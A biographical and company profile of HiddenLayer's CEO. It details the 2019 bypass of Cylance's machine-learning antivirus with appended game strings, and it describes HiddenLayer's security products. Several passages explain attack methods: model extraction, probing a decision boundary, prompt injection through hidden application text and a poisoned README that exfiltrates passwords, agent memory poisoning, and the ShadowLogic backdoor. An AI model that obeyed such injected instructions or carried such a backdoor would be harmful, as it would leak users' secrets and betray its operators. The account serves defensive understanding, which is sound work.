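# Chris "Tito" Sestito, co-founder and CEO of HiddenLayer

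## Malware research at Cylance and the 2019 bypass of its detection model

Chris "Tito" Sestito is the co-founder and CEO of HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells software to protect AI models and agents from attack. HiddenLayer announced a $100 million funding round in September 2026, according to *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026).

Sestito previously worked in malware research, including about five years at Cylance, a security company whose antivirus product relied on machine learning. He traces HiddenLayer's origins to an attack on that product. In July 2019, two outside researchers showed that the product would classify most malware as harmless if they added some text from a video game to the file.

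### Signatures and classifiers

Traditional antivirus software depends on signatures, each a stretch of code or text unique to one known malicious program. The software lets a new malicious program through until the vendor's analysts have obtained it, studied it, written a signature and sent it to customers. Criminals can also alter a known program slightly so that the signature no longer matches.

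Cylance built its main product, CylancePROTECT, around a classifier, a machine-learning model that in this case sorts files into malicious and harmless. A parser measures the file's features (its size, its structure, how random its contents look, and which text strings it contains), and the model combines them into a score between −1000 (most malicious) and +1000 (most harmless). Cylance's staff trained the model on about a billion files, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Because new malware tends to share features with old malware, a classifier can detect malicious files that no analyst has examined. In a test that Cylance commissioned from SE Labs, a 2015 version of the software detected malicious programs that did not appear until 2016 and 2018.

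An adversarial attack is an attempt to fool, copy or corrupt a machine-learning model, often through its inputs. In one kind, which HiddenLayer calls an inference attack, the attacker studies a working model's answers to learn how it decides, then uses that knowledge against it. Sestito gave an example on the podcast *Genealogy of Cybersecurity*, in the episode "Innovation Sandbox Winner, Hidden Layer, on ML System Attacks and MITRE Atlas". Someone who wants to copy a company's advertising model can open an account, browse the web and record which adverts appear. With enough of these records, they can train a substitute that gives much the same results. They can then test attacks on the substitute in private, and approach the real model only when they have one that works.

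### From US Foods to Cylance

Sestito started out as a malware analyst at US Foods, a food distributor, according to Andrew Monaghan, host of the podcast Sales Bluebird, who went through Sestito's LinkedIn history during an April 2023 interview. Sestito then joined Cylance as a malware analyst, "quite early in their development" in Monaghan's words, and moved up through its threat research side over five years.

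Part of the work at Cylance concerned how to label malware. Sestito told Genealogy of Cybersecurity that the antivirus industry favoured frightening names such as "Trojan" or "virus", which tell a customer little about what a malicious program does. Machine learning made the problem worse. People classify WannaCry, the 2017 outbreak, as ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment), but the program also spreads by itself and exploits a security hole, and a model won't necessarily treat the ransom as its defining feature. Sestito also argued that a training set's size matters less than how well it represents the good and bad files the model will encounter in use. The 2019 bypass exploited a fault of roughly this kind, in which the model overestimated how much certain harmless-looking text reveals about a file.

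BlackBerry announced on 16 November 2018 that it would buy Cylance for $1.4 billion in cash, as Reisinger reported in *BlackBerry Will Buy Cybersecurity Firm Cylance for $1.4 Billion* (2018). It also took on unvested employee incentive awards. BlackBerry listed the purchase as complete in its annual filing for fiscal 2019, which ended in February 2019. Sestito stayed for about a year and a half afterwards and helped merge the two companies' teams and projects. Counting from completion, that puts his departure in the second half of 2020 and his arrival at Cylance around 2015, though no source gives exact dates.

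Sources differ on Sestito's last title. Monaghan, working from LinkedIn, said "Director of Threat Research, I think", and Sestito answered "That's right", though the reply may have referred to the second half of the question, about staying on after the sale. Later in the interview, Sestito gave the title held at the time of the 2019 attack as Vice President of Research and Intelligence, a job that covered product work, threat research and data science. HiddenLayer says on its website only that Sestito "was leading Threat Research". The two titles may belong to different dates, or one may be inexact. Either way, Sestito held a senior research post when the bypass became public.

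### How the bypass worked

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who ran a small Sydney security firm called Skylight Cyber, published their method in *Cylance, I Kill You!* on 18 July 2019. They described themselves as neither AI experts nor even "power users". Ashkenazy later said the analysis, bypass and write-up took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

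The researchers worked on their own copy of the product, which logged a score for each file. By taking the software apart, they found a way to run the scoring component by itself and test as many files as they liked without Cylance knowing. In their first test, they changed a single byte of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. Cylance still detected it, with a score of −852. They estimated that many rival products would have missed the altered file.

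The model turned each file into a list of 7,000 numbers. Most of these reflected things that an attacker cannot easily change without breaking the program, such as how the file is divided into sections. But many depended on which text strings the file contained, and anyone can add text to the end of a program file without changing how it runs. The researchers therefore needed to know which strings the model associated with harmless software.

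Cylance's product also included a list of exceptions, covering a few dozen families of legitimate programs, that could overrule the model's score. One entry was named after a popular online game. From this, Ashkenazy and Zini guessed that the model had wrongly flagged the game as malware, that Cylance had added the exception as a quick fix, and that it had later retrained the model to score the game correctly. Such retraining could make the model give too much weight to the game's text as a sign that a file was safe. They bought the game, copied the strings from its main program file and added them to the altered Mimikatz. Its score rose from −852 to +999.

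The strings worked through the ordinary score, so the malware did not have to qualify for the exceptions list. The researchers had considered trying to make it qualify but dropped the idea because the comparison used thousands of features.

The table below shows the arithmetic in a toy example. Every feature weight in it is invented, and the real model was far larger, passing its 7,000 numbers through three successive matrix multiplications. The last row uses tanh, a function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Skylight Cyber reported functions of this type in Cylance's model.

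| Invented feature | Invented weight | Original malware | Same malware with game text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that inserts itself into other programs | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Unusually random contents | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Incorrect checksum | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 40 strings found in the game | +0.3 each | 0 | +12 |
| Sum | | −8 | +4 |
| Score: 1000 × tanh(sum ÷ 4) | | −964 | +762 |

The three warning signs are still in the right-hand column, and the model still counts them, but forty weak signs that the file is harmless outweigh them. A human analyst would dismiss the added text at once because it doesn't affect what the program does, but a model that sums weights can't discount it unless its designers build in a way to do so.

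### The test results

Skylight Cyber tried the method on the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, and reported success with all ten. It then tried 384 malicious files from online collections, and close to 90% of them passed as harmless.

Published figures for the larger sample differ somewhat. Skylight Cyber reported 88.54%, which works out to 340 files, from a version of the test in which the researchers added the text more than once. Vice reported about 84%, and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gave "over 83%". The lower figures probably describe a single addition, because Vice reported an average score of 0.63 after the change (630 on the longer scale), whereas the repeated additions brought the average to 750.

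Other parts of a security product may stop a malicious program once it starts to run, even if the model gave it a low-risk score, so Ashkenazy and Zini also ran altered files on virtual machines with CylancePROTECT installed. Nothing blocked them. Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the product did include signatures and fixed rules, but that the AI took precedence in detection. Permeh also conceded, about the features of good files, that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

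### Cylance's reply and the dispute over "universal"

Skylight Cyber did not warn Cylance before publishing. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called this "completely irresponsible". According to SearchSecurity, Ashkenazy defended the decision by saying that the researchers did not consider the method a software vulnerability, and that their target was the idea of relying on AI alone, with Cylance as a convenient test subject. They did withhold the game's name at first to give Cylance time to respond.

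BlackBerry Cylance (2019) acknowledged the problem and promised a fix within days. On 21 July it said the technique "was not a universal bypass as reported" but could get past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The company announced that it had changed the parser to detect tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features most open to manipulation.

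In the toy example, the parser change would amount to ignoring text appended to a file. The second change resembles capping the strings' contribution. With a cap of 3 points, the sum is −5 and the score about −848, so the malware stays blocked. Removing the string features brings the score back to −964. Each of these changes has a drawback, because strings also help the model recognise legitimate programs. Ashkenazy expected a proper fix to be slow for that reason. Cylance had given games special treatment to avoid false alarms, and retraining the model without bringing the alarms back "can't be that simple".

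The most useful outside assessment came on 1 August from the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software flaws with sponsorship from the US government. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), by Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, cited a reported success rate of about 85% and the 50% that Cylance had found in its own tests. "Either way," they wrote, an attacker would need little effort. This makes the dispute over the word largely unimportant. Cylance was literally right, because the method did not work on every file. But even at a 50% success rate, an attacker whose first file failed could prepare another, and the same text worked on unrelated kinds of malware.

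Spring and Householder expected the fix to stop the particular strings that Skylight Cyber had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. But they thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering, because neural networks of similar structure had proved easy to deceive in face recognition and self-driving cars' vision systems. They acknowledged that this was an argument from analogy and that they knew of no public evidence on whether files behave like images in this respect. They advised keeping signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning, which Ashkenazy and Zini had also recommended. A day later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) directed users to Spring and Householder's note.

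Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" the flaw. But on 7 September Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus, and said it could not check Cylance's statement that the business edition was safe. Skylight Cyber released the game's name and the strings that day.

### HiddenLayer's version of the event

HiddenLayer's website describes the incident in stronger terms, stating that "attackers" had exploited Cylance's Windows model with an inference attack and could produce files able to "infect every Cylance customer". It says the three future founders, Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard, "came face to face" with this attack and worked on the response. Sestito similarly said on Sales Bluebird that someone attacked the model in 2019 by a novel method, and that "we led the response effort, myself and the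 co founders". He did not identify the attackers there.

The product, year and method all match the Skylight Cyber research, and HiddenLayer has confirmed the connection. In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 1 February 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) linked to Skylight Cyber's post for a detailed description of the attack HiddenLayer's founders had dealt with. Malcolm Harkins, its chief security and trust officer, signed the submission. In an interview with ReversingLabs (2025), he also named "Cylance, I Kill You" as the event that led to HiddenLayer. Both confirmations come from Harkins, who is not a founder.

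The word "attackers" seems misleading, because Ashkenazy and Zini were researchers who published their work under their own names. "Infect every Cylance customer" also needs qualification, because a file that evades detection infects no one until a criminal delivers it and gets it to run. But customers relied on the same model, so a file that evaded one copy would probably evade the others.

The term "inference attack" also fits only loosely. The researchers studied the scores, but they learned most of what they needed by taking the software apart and reading the model's data. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the case as an adversarial example, meaning an input altered so that a model misjudges it. This distinction matters for Harkins's claim to ReversingLabs that monitoring the model while it ran would have let Cylance detect and prevent the event. Such monitoring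 might have flagged the altered files when they reached a customer's computer, but it probably could not have caught the research itself, which took place on a private copy.

The founders' part in the response is harder to check. Cylance's named spokesman in July 2019 was Permeh, and neither the company's statements nor the press reports from that month mention Sestito, Burns or Ballard. Harkins said that the founders were "the threat research and data science team" assigned to the repair, and that they spent months on it. He also said that BlackBerry spent significant resources and lost some customer renewals because of the episode. But Harkins had already left Cylance by then and was, by his own description, "off on the sidelines". His claim about the founders is still plausible, because Sestito's job covered the relevant teams, and HiddenLayer's biography of Ballard says he worked at Cylance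 on reverse engineering malware and, with the data scientists, on the antivirus product itself. Months of work would also fit with Cylance announcing a fix after three days, if a quick patch came first and deeper changes to the model followed.

No source documents any criminal use of the bypass. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* reproduces a case record from ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and labels the case an "Exercise" by Skylight Cyber. AVID also credits the researchers and mentions no victims. Criminals had the opportunity, since the strings were public from September 2019 while the home edition was still vulnerable, according to Skylight Cyber. A successful bypass raises no alarm, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody tried.

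Sestito recalled that he and the other founders concluded from the episode that "this is going to be a problem for the whole world," for everyone who builds machine learning into a product. Spring and Householder had warned more narrowly in August 2019 that Skylight Cyber's method would probably expose similar weaknesses in other security products that used machine learning. The CERT Coordination Center recommended older detection methods as a backstop. HiddenLayer instead told the standards institute in 2024 that none of the conventional controls or compliance frameworks in place at Cylance had mitigated the attack, and that AI needed purpose-built protection, which the company had been selling since 2022.

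## Founding HiddenLayer and its first two funding rounds, 2022 to 2023

After the 2019 bypass, Sestito, Burns and Ballard worked together at two more security companies, Agari and Qualys, before starting HiddenLayer. On Sales Bluebird, Sestito described them as "traveling together sort of as a pack". If he left BlackBerry in the second half of 2020, he spent less than two years at the two companies combined.

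Little is on record about Sestito's work at Qualys or Agari. HiddenLayer's biography of him groups his general duties at Cylance, Qualys and Agari together, including leading research and data science teams, managing patents and overseeing the transition when a company changed hands. According to its more specific biography of Ballard, he worked in data science at Agari on business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain money. At Qualys he worked on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches computers for suspicious behaviour. Sestito later explained HiddenLayer's first product by comparing it to EDR.

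All three founders had technical backgrounds. Ballard had reverse engineered malware at Cylance and helped decide how to classify it. Burns, a machine-learning engineer who specialised in automation, according to HiddenLayer's company page, became chief scientist. Sestito became CEO and chairs the board. Ballard was chief technology officer at the launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform*. By September 2023 he was chief information officer, according to VentureBeat's *HiddenLayer raises $50M to bolster defenses of enterprise AI models*. Jacob Rideout, who had also worked at Agari, succeeded him as chief technology officer, according to HiddenLayer.

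### The launch and the seed round

HiddenLayer (2022) dates the company's founding to March 2022 and its public launch to 19 July. These dates are more reliable than the one given by Sales Bluebird's host, Monaghan, who put the company's "coming out" in April 2022, perhaps because Sestito's LinkedIn profile has the job starting then.

HiddenLayer announced a $6 million seed round when it launched. Ten Eleven Ventures, which invests only in cybersecurity, led the round. FinSMEs (2022) reported that the firm put in $4.75 million and that Secure Octane also invested. Ten Eleven had previously backed Cylance, the founders' former employer, according to HiddenLayer.

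The company launched with one product, machine learning detection and response (MLDR), which monitors a model while it runs. On 25 October it added a model scanner and a reporting dashboard and began selling the three together as a platform. SiliconANGLE's *New HiddenLayer platform provides protection for machine learning models* (2022) reported that the company was still looking for design partners, early customers who help shape a product.

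SiliconANGLE also quoted Harkins, an existing customer then at Epiphany Systems, who praised the team's expertise. He was a former Cylance colleague, so he was not a disinterested reference, and HiddenLayer (2023) announced his move to the company a year later.

### How the model scanner works

The scanner addresses a danger that exists before anyone queries a model. Most companies don't train every model from scratch. Their data scientists download ready-made ones from public collections such as Hugging Face. Some common model file formats, including Python's pickle, can hold commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. An attacker can therefore hide malicious code in a working model, upload it and wait for someone to open it.

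Sestito told Sales Bluebird that ordinary security tools would miss such an attack. Antivirus software did not scan model files, he said, and EDR would not react to something that started inside a Python process, where data scientists do their normal work. The scanner was meant to check model files for malicious code, "like an antivirus for models". In its datasheet, HiddenLayer recommends scanning a model before it goes into production. VentureBeat reported that for customers of the data company Databricks, the scanner ran each time the model loaded.

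The scanner's second check is for models that a company has built itself. The company records a "known good state" of the finished model, and the scanner compares later copies with it. A standard way to compare them is to calculate a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if even one byte of the file does. A different hash shows that the file has changed, but not whether an attacker altered it or a colleague retrained the model.

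This comparison is less useful the more often a model changes. Sestito said that some models he had seen stayed in use for years, while some organisations built a new one for each customer every night. Fraud models changed fairly little, while trading models changed very often. An alarm at every change would be useless for a model that changes nightly, so its defenders have to rely mainly on the search for malicious code. Neither check would have helped Cylance in 2019, because Skylight Cyber's researchers left the model unchanged and altered the files it classified.

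In the same April 2023 interview, Sestito said that HiddenLayer's researchers had found "over 500 examples" of compromised models online. He did not say where they had found them or what counted as compromised. That September, an investor in the company put the number of open-source models on Hugging Face at 150,000. If all 500 had been there, they would have made up about 0.3% of the collection. A company that regularly downloads models would still have reason to check them.

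### How MLDR works

MLDR monitors models that are already in use. When a customer or another program sends a request, software turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that the model can process. MLDR collects these vectors and, according to most of the company's descriptions, the model's answers. It then looks for patterns in each user's behavior over many requests. In *Safeguarding AI with MLDR*, HiddenLayer keeps the details secret but says the product combines rules of thumb with machine learning. When MLDR detects an attack, it sends an alert to HiddenLayer's dashboard or to the tools the security team already uses.

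Suppose a bank's fraud model blocks payments above $6,200 from a certain type of account, and a thief with such an account wants to find the limit. The thief tries $5,000 (allowed), $7,500 (blocked), $6,250 (blocked) and $5,625 (allowed). Each attempt halves the range in which the limit can lie, so ten attempts narrow a range of $10,000 to less than $10. Each payment looks ordinary on its own, but together they form a series in which one number moves in ever smaller steps while the rest of the vector stays almost the same and the answer keeps switching between yes and no. Software can recognise this pattern without knowing that the number is a sum of money.

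Sestito said that MLDR would also show the customer what the attacker was trying to do, such as mapping the model's decision boundaries (as the thief does here), working out which features most affected its output, or copying it. The customer could then choose a response. HiddenLayer listed alerting, isolation, profiling and "misleading", which presumably means giving the attacker false answers.

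The company's main selling point was that MLDR needed no access to a customer's model or raw data. This made it easier to sell to banks and hospitals and let one product protect many kinds of model. The claim is true in a narrow sense. According to HiddenLayer's datasheet, the product observes only "vectorized inputs", but those vectors come from the customer's data, and in a simple fraud model one of the numbers may well be the payment amount. MLDR lacks only the labels that identify each number.

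The design works best when the monitor can tell that a series of requests comes from one person, so a thief who spread ten attempts over ten accounts would be harder to catch. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, is even harder to detect because it usually happens before the model goes into use, when there are no requests to watch. A monitor might still notice it if the model kept learning from its users, or if someone later exploited the planted weakness. SecurityWeek listed poisoning among four types of attack that HiddenLayer could detect, along with inference, extraction (stealing private data or the model itself) and evasion. HiddenLayer said at the launch that MLDR could analyse billions of interactions a minute, but it gave no figures for how many attacks the product caught or how often it raised a false alarm.

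### From technical work to running a company

Sestito had never founded a company before. He told Sales Bluebird that the three founders wanted to work on a problem and started a company only because it seemed the best way to do that. He called becoming a CEO one of the "symptoms of this decision" and said he was learning the job as he went.

In the first months, Sestito was most surprised by how far the job took him from technical work. He joked that HiddenLayer was an adversarial machine learning company for Burns and Ballard but a "sales and marketing company" for him. He had some preparation from earlier jobs, where he had trained salespeople and sales engineers on technical subjects. The company was still small enough for him to do a bit of everything. He described days when he talked to an investor, tried to close a sale, wrote code for a new detection method and opened a post office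 box before lunch.

Sestito was strictest about hiring. He attributed 90% of a team's success to who was on it and said that interviewing was the one thing on which people could call him an "overbearing CEO". With only about 20 people in April 2023, the company had no room for anyone who was not a major contributor. The founders hired people they already knew, so they had not yet advertised a job. Rideout came from Agari. According to HiddenLayer, Andrew Davis, the chief data scientist, had built malware-detection models at Cylance and elsewhere. The company's advisers included Cylance's former chief data scientist and Agari's former head of revenue. Sestito hired this way because it lowers the risk of a bad hire. It also meant that many of the people judging HiddenLayer's idea had been through the same events at the same company, or knew people who had.

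HiddenLayer's first head of sales was Abigail Maines, another of Sestito's former colleagues. HiddenLayer (2022) announced on 20 September 2022 that she had joined as chief revenue officer from Cybereason, a security company where she had run sales through partners and to mid-sized customers. Before that she had worked at Check Point and, earlier, at Cylance, where Sestito got to know her. He said the choice was more about the person than the post, but he also had a business reason for hiring a head of sales before a head of marketing. He argued that a start-up in a new field needs a few early customers who will give it honest feedback, and that it finds them through relationships rather than advertising.

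Maines wanted to sell through resellers and other partner companies, which Sestito admitted was unusual for a seed-stage company. Monaghan doubted the plan because resellers are generally good at selling products that buyers already ask for, and few buyers were asking for this one. He advised Sestito to spend his time explaining the problem in public and to say as little as possible about the product.

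HiddenLayer's first paying customer was a financial services firm that Sestito did not name. The firm was worried about account takeovers and fraudulent payments, and it was an easier sale than most because it already knew that someone was abusing its models. Sestito said that large companies with experienced data scientists tended to understand the threat, while others needed it explained. About 80% of the people HiddenLayer dealt with worked for their company's chief information security officer. The rest presumably came mostly from data science, the other group Sestito tried to involve.

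### The Innovation Sandbox

About two weeks after the interview, HiddenLayer won the Innovation Sandbox, a contest for start-ups at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, one of the security industry's main yearly events. Ten finalists each had three minutes on stage on 24 April 2023. Sestito opened with an AI-generated deepfake video in which he appeared to tell the judges not to vote for HiddenLayer, according to Dark Reading's *HiddenLayer Nabs Most Innovative Startup Crown at RSAC* (2023). Pangea, which sold ready-made security functions to software developers, came second.

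The judges assessed the problem, the originality of the solution, the team, and whether the market had shown that it would pay. The reason they gave in public was the importance of the problem. RSA Conference's *Growing Societal Need for AI Security Propels HiddenLayer to 2023 RSAC Innovation* (2023) quotes Christopher Young, a Microsoft executive and one of the five judges, as saying that HiddenLayer was working on "THE problem we're going to face in the next few years". The award is good evidence that experienced people in the industry took the threat seriously, but much weaker evidence that the product worked, because judges can't test a security tool during a three-minute pitch.

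RSA Conference (2023) said that finalists from the contest's 18 years had together raised more than $12.5 billion. HiddenLayer raised its next round five months after the prize, and one of the two lead investors was M12, Microsoft's venture fund. Young ran business development, strategy and ventures at Microsoft. No source connects his vote with the investment, and M12 gave other reasons for investing.

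### The $50 million Series A

HiddenLayer announced a $50 million Series A on 19 September 2023, bringing its total raised to $56 million. M12 and Moore Strategic Ventures, hedge fund manager Louis Bacon's private investment company, led the round. Booz Allen Ventures, IBM Ventures, Capital One Ventures and Ten Eleven also took part. Shearman & Sterling, the law firm that advised HiddenLayer, reported the same round size and investors.

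The company said it would spend the money on hiring, sales and marketing, and developing its platform. Its staff had nearly quadrupled in a year, and it planned to add 40 people by the end of December, twice the number who had worked there in April. It also said it protected models for Fortune 100 companies in finance, government and defence, and cybersecurity, but did not name them.

Todd Graham, the M12 partner behind the investment, explained the decision on the day of the announcement in *Why we invested in HiddenLayer’s vision of creating safer AI application* (Graham, 2023). He wrote that M12 had asked who would pay for AI security. Data science teams often had small budgets, but most CISOs had plenty of money and could spend some of it on a new threat, which matches what Sestito had said about HiddenLayer's buyers. Graham also liked that MLDR resembled tools that security teams already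 knew.

But the founders' history had first caught M12's attention. Graham wrote that they had been through an attack that cut a leading security tool's effectiveness "to near-zero". That overstates the 2019 bypass, which helped only malware that had been altered.

Some investors had a use for the product. A managing director at Booz Allen Ventures said in the announcement that the firm saw HiddenLayer as a partner that could protect its own AI systems. HiddenLayer's company page lists representatives of three investors, M12, Moore Strategic Ventures and Ten Eleven, on the board that Sestito chairs, along with Josh Lemos, the CISO of the software company GitLab.

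## HiddenLayer's growth and Sestito's role as CEO, 2024 to 2026

HiddenLayer designed its first products around classifiers and similar models. After the Series A, companies began to put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into their own products, and HiddenLayer began building products for those models too. The entry *HiddenLayer AISec Platform* in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI describes the company's next product as a "GenAI Protection Suite" and lists prompt injection first among the attacks it detects.

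In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will process, so that the system follows them. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, and cannot reliably distinguish between them. For example, if a company uses a model to summarise job applications, an applicant could add a line in white type, invisible to the recruiter, telling the model to recommend them. Unlike the text that Skylight Cyber added to malware in 2019, which could only shift a score, injected instructions can direct what a model does.

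If a model only writes text, the damage from an injected instruction is often limited to a bad answer. An agent is a language model that can use tools to search files, send messages or run programs, so an injected instruction can become an action. Scanning the model before release doesn't help much, because the attacker's text may arrive in an email months later. HiddenLayer addresses this with runtime security, which monitors models and agents while they are in use and blocks attacks. Its MLDR product already did this for older models.

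The move to text weakened one of the company's old selling points, that it needed no access to customers' raw data. The software has to read a prompt to find hidden instructions or remove passwords. HiddenLayer (2025) still made the old claim in its standard company description in December 2025, but the company had dropped it from its announcements by the summer of 2026. A bank considering the product now has to ask where the software runs and who can see what it reads. HiddenLayer says that data in its government version stays on the customer's own systems and that nobody outside can see it unless the customer shares it.

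### Two products for agents

HiddenLayer launched Agentic Runtime Security on 23 March 2026 (HiddenLayer, 2026). It connects to the gateways that carry agents' traffic and the frameworks that run the agents, so customers don't have to rewrite their applications. It reconstructs each session, including the data and tools the agent used and any other agents it dealt with. Security analysts can search these sessions for odd behaviour and turn findings into rules. The product looks for prompt injection, malicious tool calls and attempts to move data out of the company, and it can cut an agent's access, redact sensitive data or block an action.

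Sestito argued at the launch that a compromised agent can do damage "in seconds", before any person could step in. If that is right, the software has to block agents by itself, and a false alarm would stop legitimate work rather than just waste an analyst's time. HiddenLayer published no detection or false-alarm rates with the launch.

Agent Harness Security followed on 3 August and covers agents that write software. A harness is the software around a model that supplies it with context, memory and tools and carries out the actions it chooses. In *Agent Harness Security*, an article on HiddenLayer's website, Purewal (2026) wrote that the company's researchers had spent a year studying attacks on coding agents. One method they tried was planting instructions in the stored memory of Cursor, a popular coding tool. All the attacks exploited the harness and did not have to attack the language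 model directly.

The product works through hooks, points at which a coding tool lets other software inspect or change what the agent is doing, and it follows a whole session. For example, a developer might ask an agent to set up a project downloaded from the internet. The project's README, the file that explains how to use it, could contain a hidden instruction to send the developer's passwords to an outside address. The agent would then read the README, open a settings file that holds passwords, and prepare a command that connects to the internet. Agents do each of these things every day, so only the sequence reveals the attack. MLDR tracked series of requests for the same reason.

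According to HiddenLayer, the software can intervene at each step by detecting the instruction in the README, redacting the passwords before the model sees them, and blocking the command. It also looks for malicious or unexpected packages being installed and for code disguised to get past a reviewer. When a tool returns a poisoned answer, the software can add a correction to the agent's context so that an automated build can continue without waiting for a developer.

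How much of this a customer gets depends on the coding tool. Some tools let outside software block an action, while others may only let it monitor. Purewal acknowledged this limit and said the product reports what it enforced, what it only monitored and what the tool did not allow. A customer whose tool allows only monitoring will still learn about some attacks only after they have happened.

There is little public evidence of how well HiddenLayer's products work. The company's product page, *Secure the AI Harness Behind Autonomous Agents*, advertises a reduction of more than 75% in "exposure to AI exploits", which has no standard definition. HiddenLayer also quoted outside executives in its two launch announcements. Caroline Wong of Axari said the new capabilities gave her company visibility it had lacked. The executives from AstraZeneca and Zivian Health spoke about the need to monitor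 agents and did not mention HiddenLayer's software.

### Research and patents

HiddenLayer's researchers, rather than Sestito, deserve the credit for its technical findings. In 2024 they published one of their best-known results, ShadowLogic, a way of planting a backdoor in a model. A model file usually contains both the weights learned in training and a computational graph, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an answer. ShadowLogic changes the graph so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, then gives the answer the attacker chose. The backdoor is part of the model's own arithmetic, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss it. Retraining may not remove it, because retraining normally changes only the weights. A company could still detect the change by comparing the file with a known good copy.

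The researchers also compiled the Adversarial Prompt Engineering Taxonomy, which sorts the ways people word prompts to make a model misbehave. Testers can use it to see which kinds of attack they have not yet tried. HiddenLayer (2026) calls it the first comprehensive taxonomy of its kind. The company also says its researchers "hold 39 granted patents and 65 pending patents", and its product page credits their work with more than 50 CVEs, which are entries in the public register of software flaws. The CVEs are probably better evidence of useful work, since each identifies a specific flaw that others can look up. A patent shows that an examiner accepted an idea as new, not that the idea stops attacks.

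### The $100 million Series B

HiddenLayer announced its $100 million Series B on 2 September 2026. Delta-v Capital, a growth investor that manages more than $1.6 billion, led the round. Morgan Stanley joined as a new investor, and Ten Eleven Ventures, M12 and Booz Allen Ventures invested again. IBM Ventures, Capital One Ventures and Moore Strategic Ventures, which had co-led the Series A with M12, were not listed as investors in the round. Investors sit out later rounds for many reasons, so little can be inferred from their absence alone.

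The round brought the total raised to about $156 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). That figure matches the sum of the three rounds. HiddenLayer did not disclose a valuation in its announcement, and neither SiliconANGLE nor Arghire reported one, so it is unclear how large a share of the company the new investors bought.

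Most of HiddenLayer's plans for the money concern the two agent products. The company also intends to hire, work more closely with the partners that resell its software, and expand abroad, starting with Europe.

Several of the partnerships HiddenLayer announced in 2026 fit the strategy that Abigail Maines, its first sales chief, favoured in 2023. In June, it joined a programme run by Databricks, whose customers already used HiddenLayer's model scanner, to extend its monitoring to models and agents in use. The same month it announced a joint offering with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models whose agent platform it had tested and adopted for its own staff. Later in the year it became a founding member of an alliance run by the software company ServiceNow, which gives it a way to reach ServiceNow's customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia also joined, as did Cisco, WitnessAI and Zenity,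 which sell their own AI security products and can reach the same customers through the alliance.

### Revenue and customers

HiddenLayer said that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscription contracts, had grown more than tenfold over the past year. SiliconANGLE reported that Sestito told TechCrunch it was now in the tens of millions of dollars.

ARR in the "tens of millions" is less than $100 million, so before growing more than tenfold in a year it must have been less than $10 million, and it may have been much lower. If ARR is now $30 million, for example, it was under $3 million in 2025, three years after HiddenLayer launched and about two years after it had raised $56 million. Sestito had said in 2023 that many buyers needed the threat explained to them, and judging by these figures, persuading them seems to have taken a long time.

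More than 90% of the current ARR is also less than a year old. Most customers on annual contracts have not yet had to decide whether to renew, so the growth shows that companies are willing to buy the software, but not whether they will keep it.

HiddenLayer said it signed more than 50 new platform customers in the same period. It named their industries, including banking, insurance, pharmaceuticals and airlines, but not the companies. In the $30 million example, the increase would be at least $27 million, or about $540,000 for each of 50 new customers. The real average is probably different, because existing customers may have bought more and one large contract could account for much of the total.

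HiddenLayer says it helps one large customer, "a leading frontier model provider" (a developer of the most advanced AI models), secure more than 700 million weekly users. SiliconANGLE reported that the company would not name the provider. HiddenLayer has not said how much of the provider's traffic its software checks or what the provider pays, so the provider's user count is a poor guide to the size of the contract.

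All of these figures come from Sestito or the company, which is privately held and does not publish audited accounts. Investors put in another $100 million, which offers some support for the figures because they would normally examine a company's contracts before investing. Mark Hatfield of Ten Eleven Ventures said the growth showed that security teams had concluded AI "needs its own category of protection". His firm has invested in HiddenLayer since the seed round and gains if others agree.

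### Government work

HiddenLayer's government announcements cover both contracts that pay the company and programmes that only let it compete or take part. The largest sums in these announcements are totals for whole programmes.

| Programme | Sum announced | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force contract, October 2023 | $1.25 million | HiddenLayer's contract |
| Air Force contract, April 2024 | $1.8 million | HiddenLayer's contract, with university researchers |
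| SHIELD, December 2025 | $151 billion | Upper limit on all orders from all companies |
| Prometheus, August 2026 | $60 million | The whole project over three years, if Congress provides the money |

The two Air Force contracts, worth $3.05 million together, came through AFWERX, the service's innovation arm. HiddenLayer (2023) announced the first for its "Machine Learning Security (MLSec) Platform", and HiddenLayer (2024) announced the second for "AI Detection & Response". The new name follows the company's wider move beyond classifiers. University at Buffalo's *UB partnership receives $1.8 million award to accelerate security for AI adoption* confirms the second contract and adds that four of the university's faculty members would work on the project.

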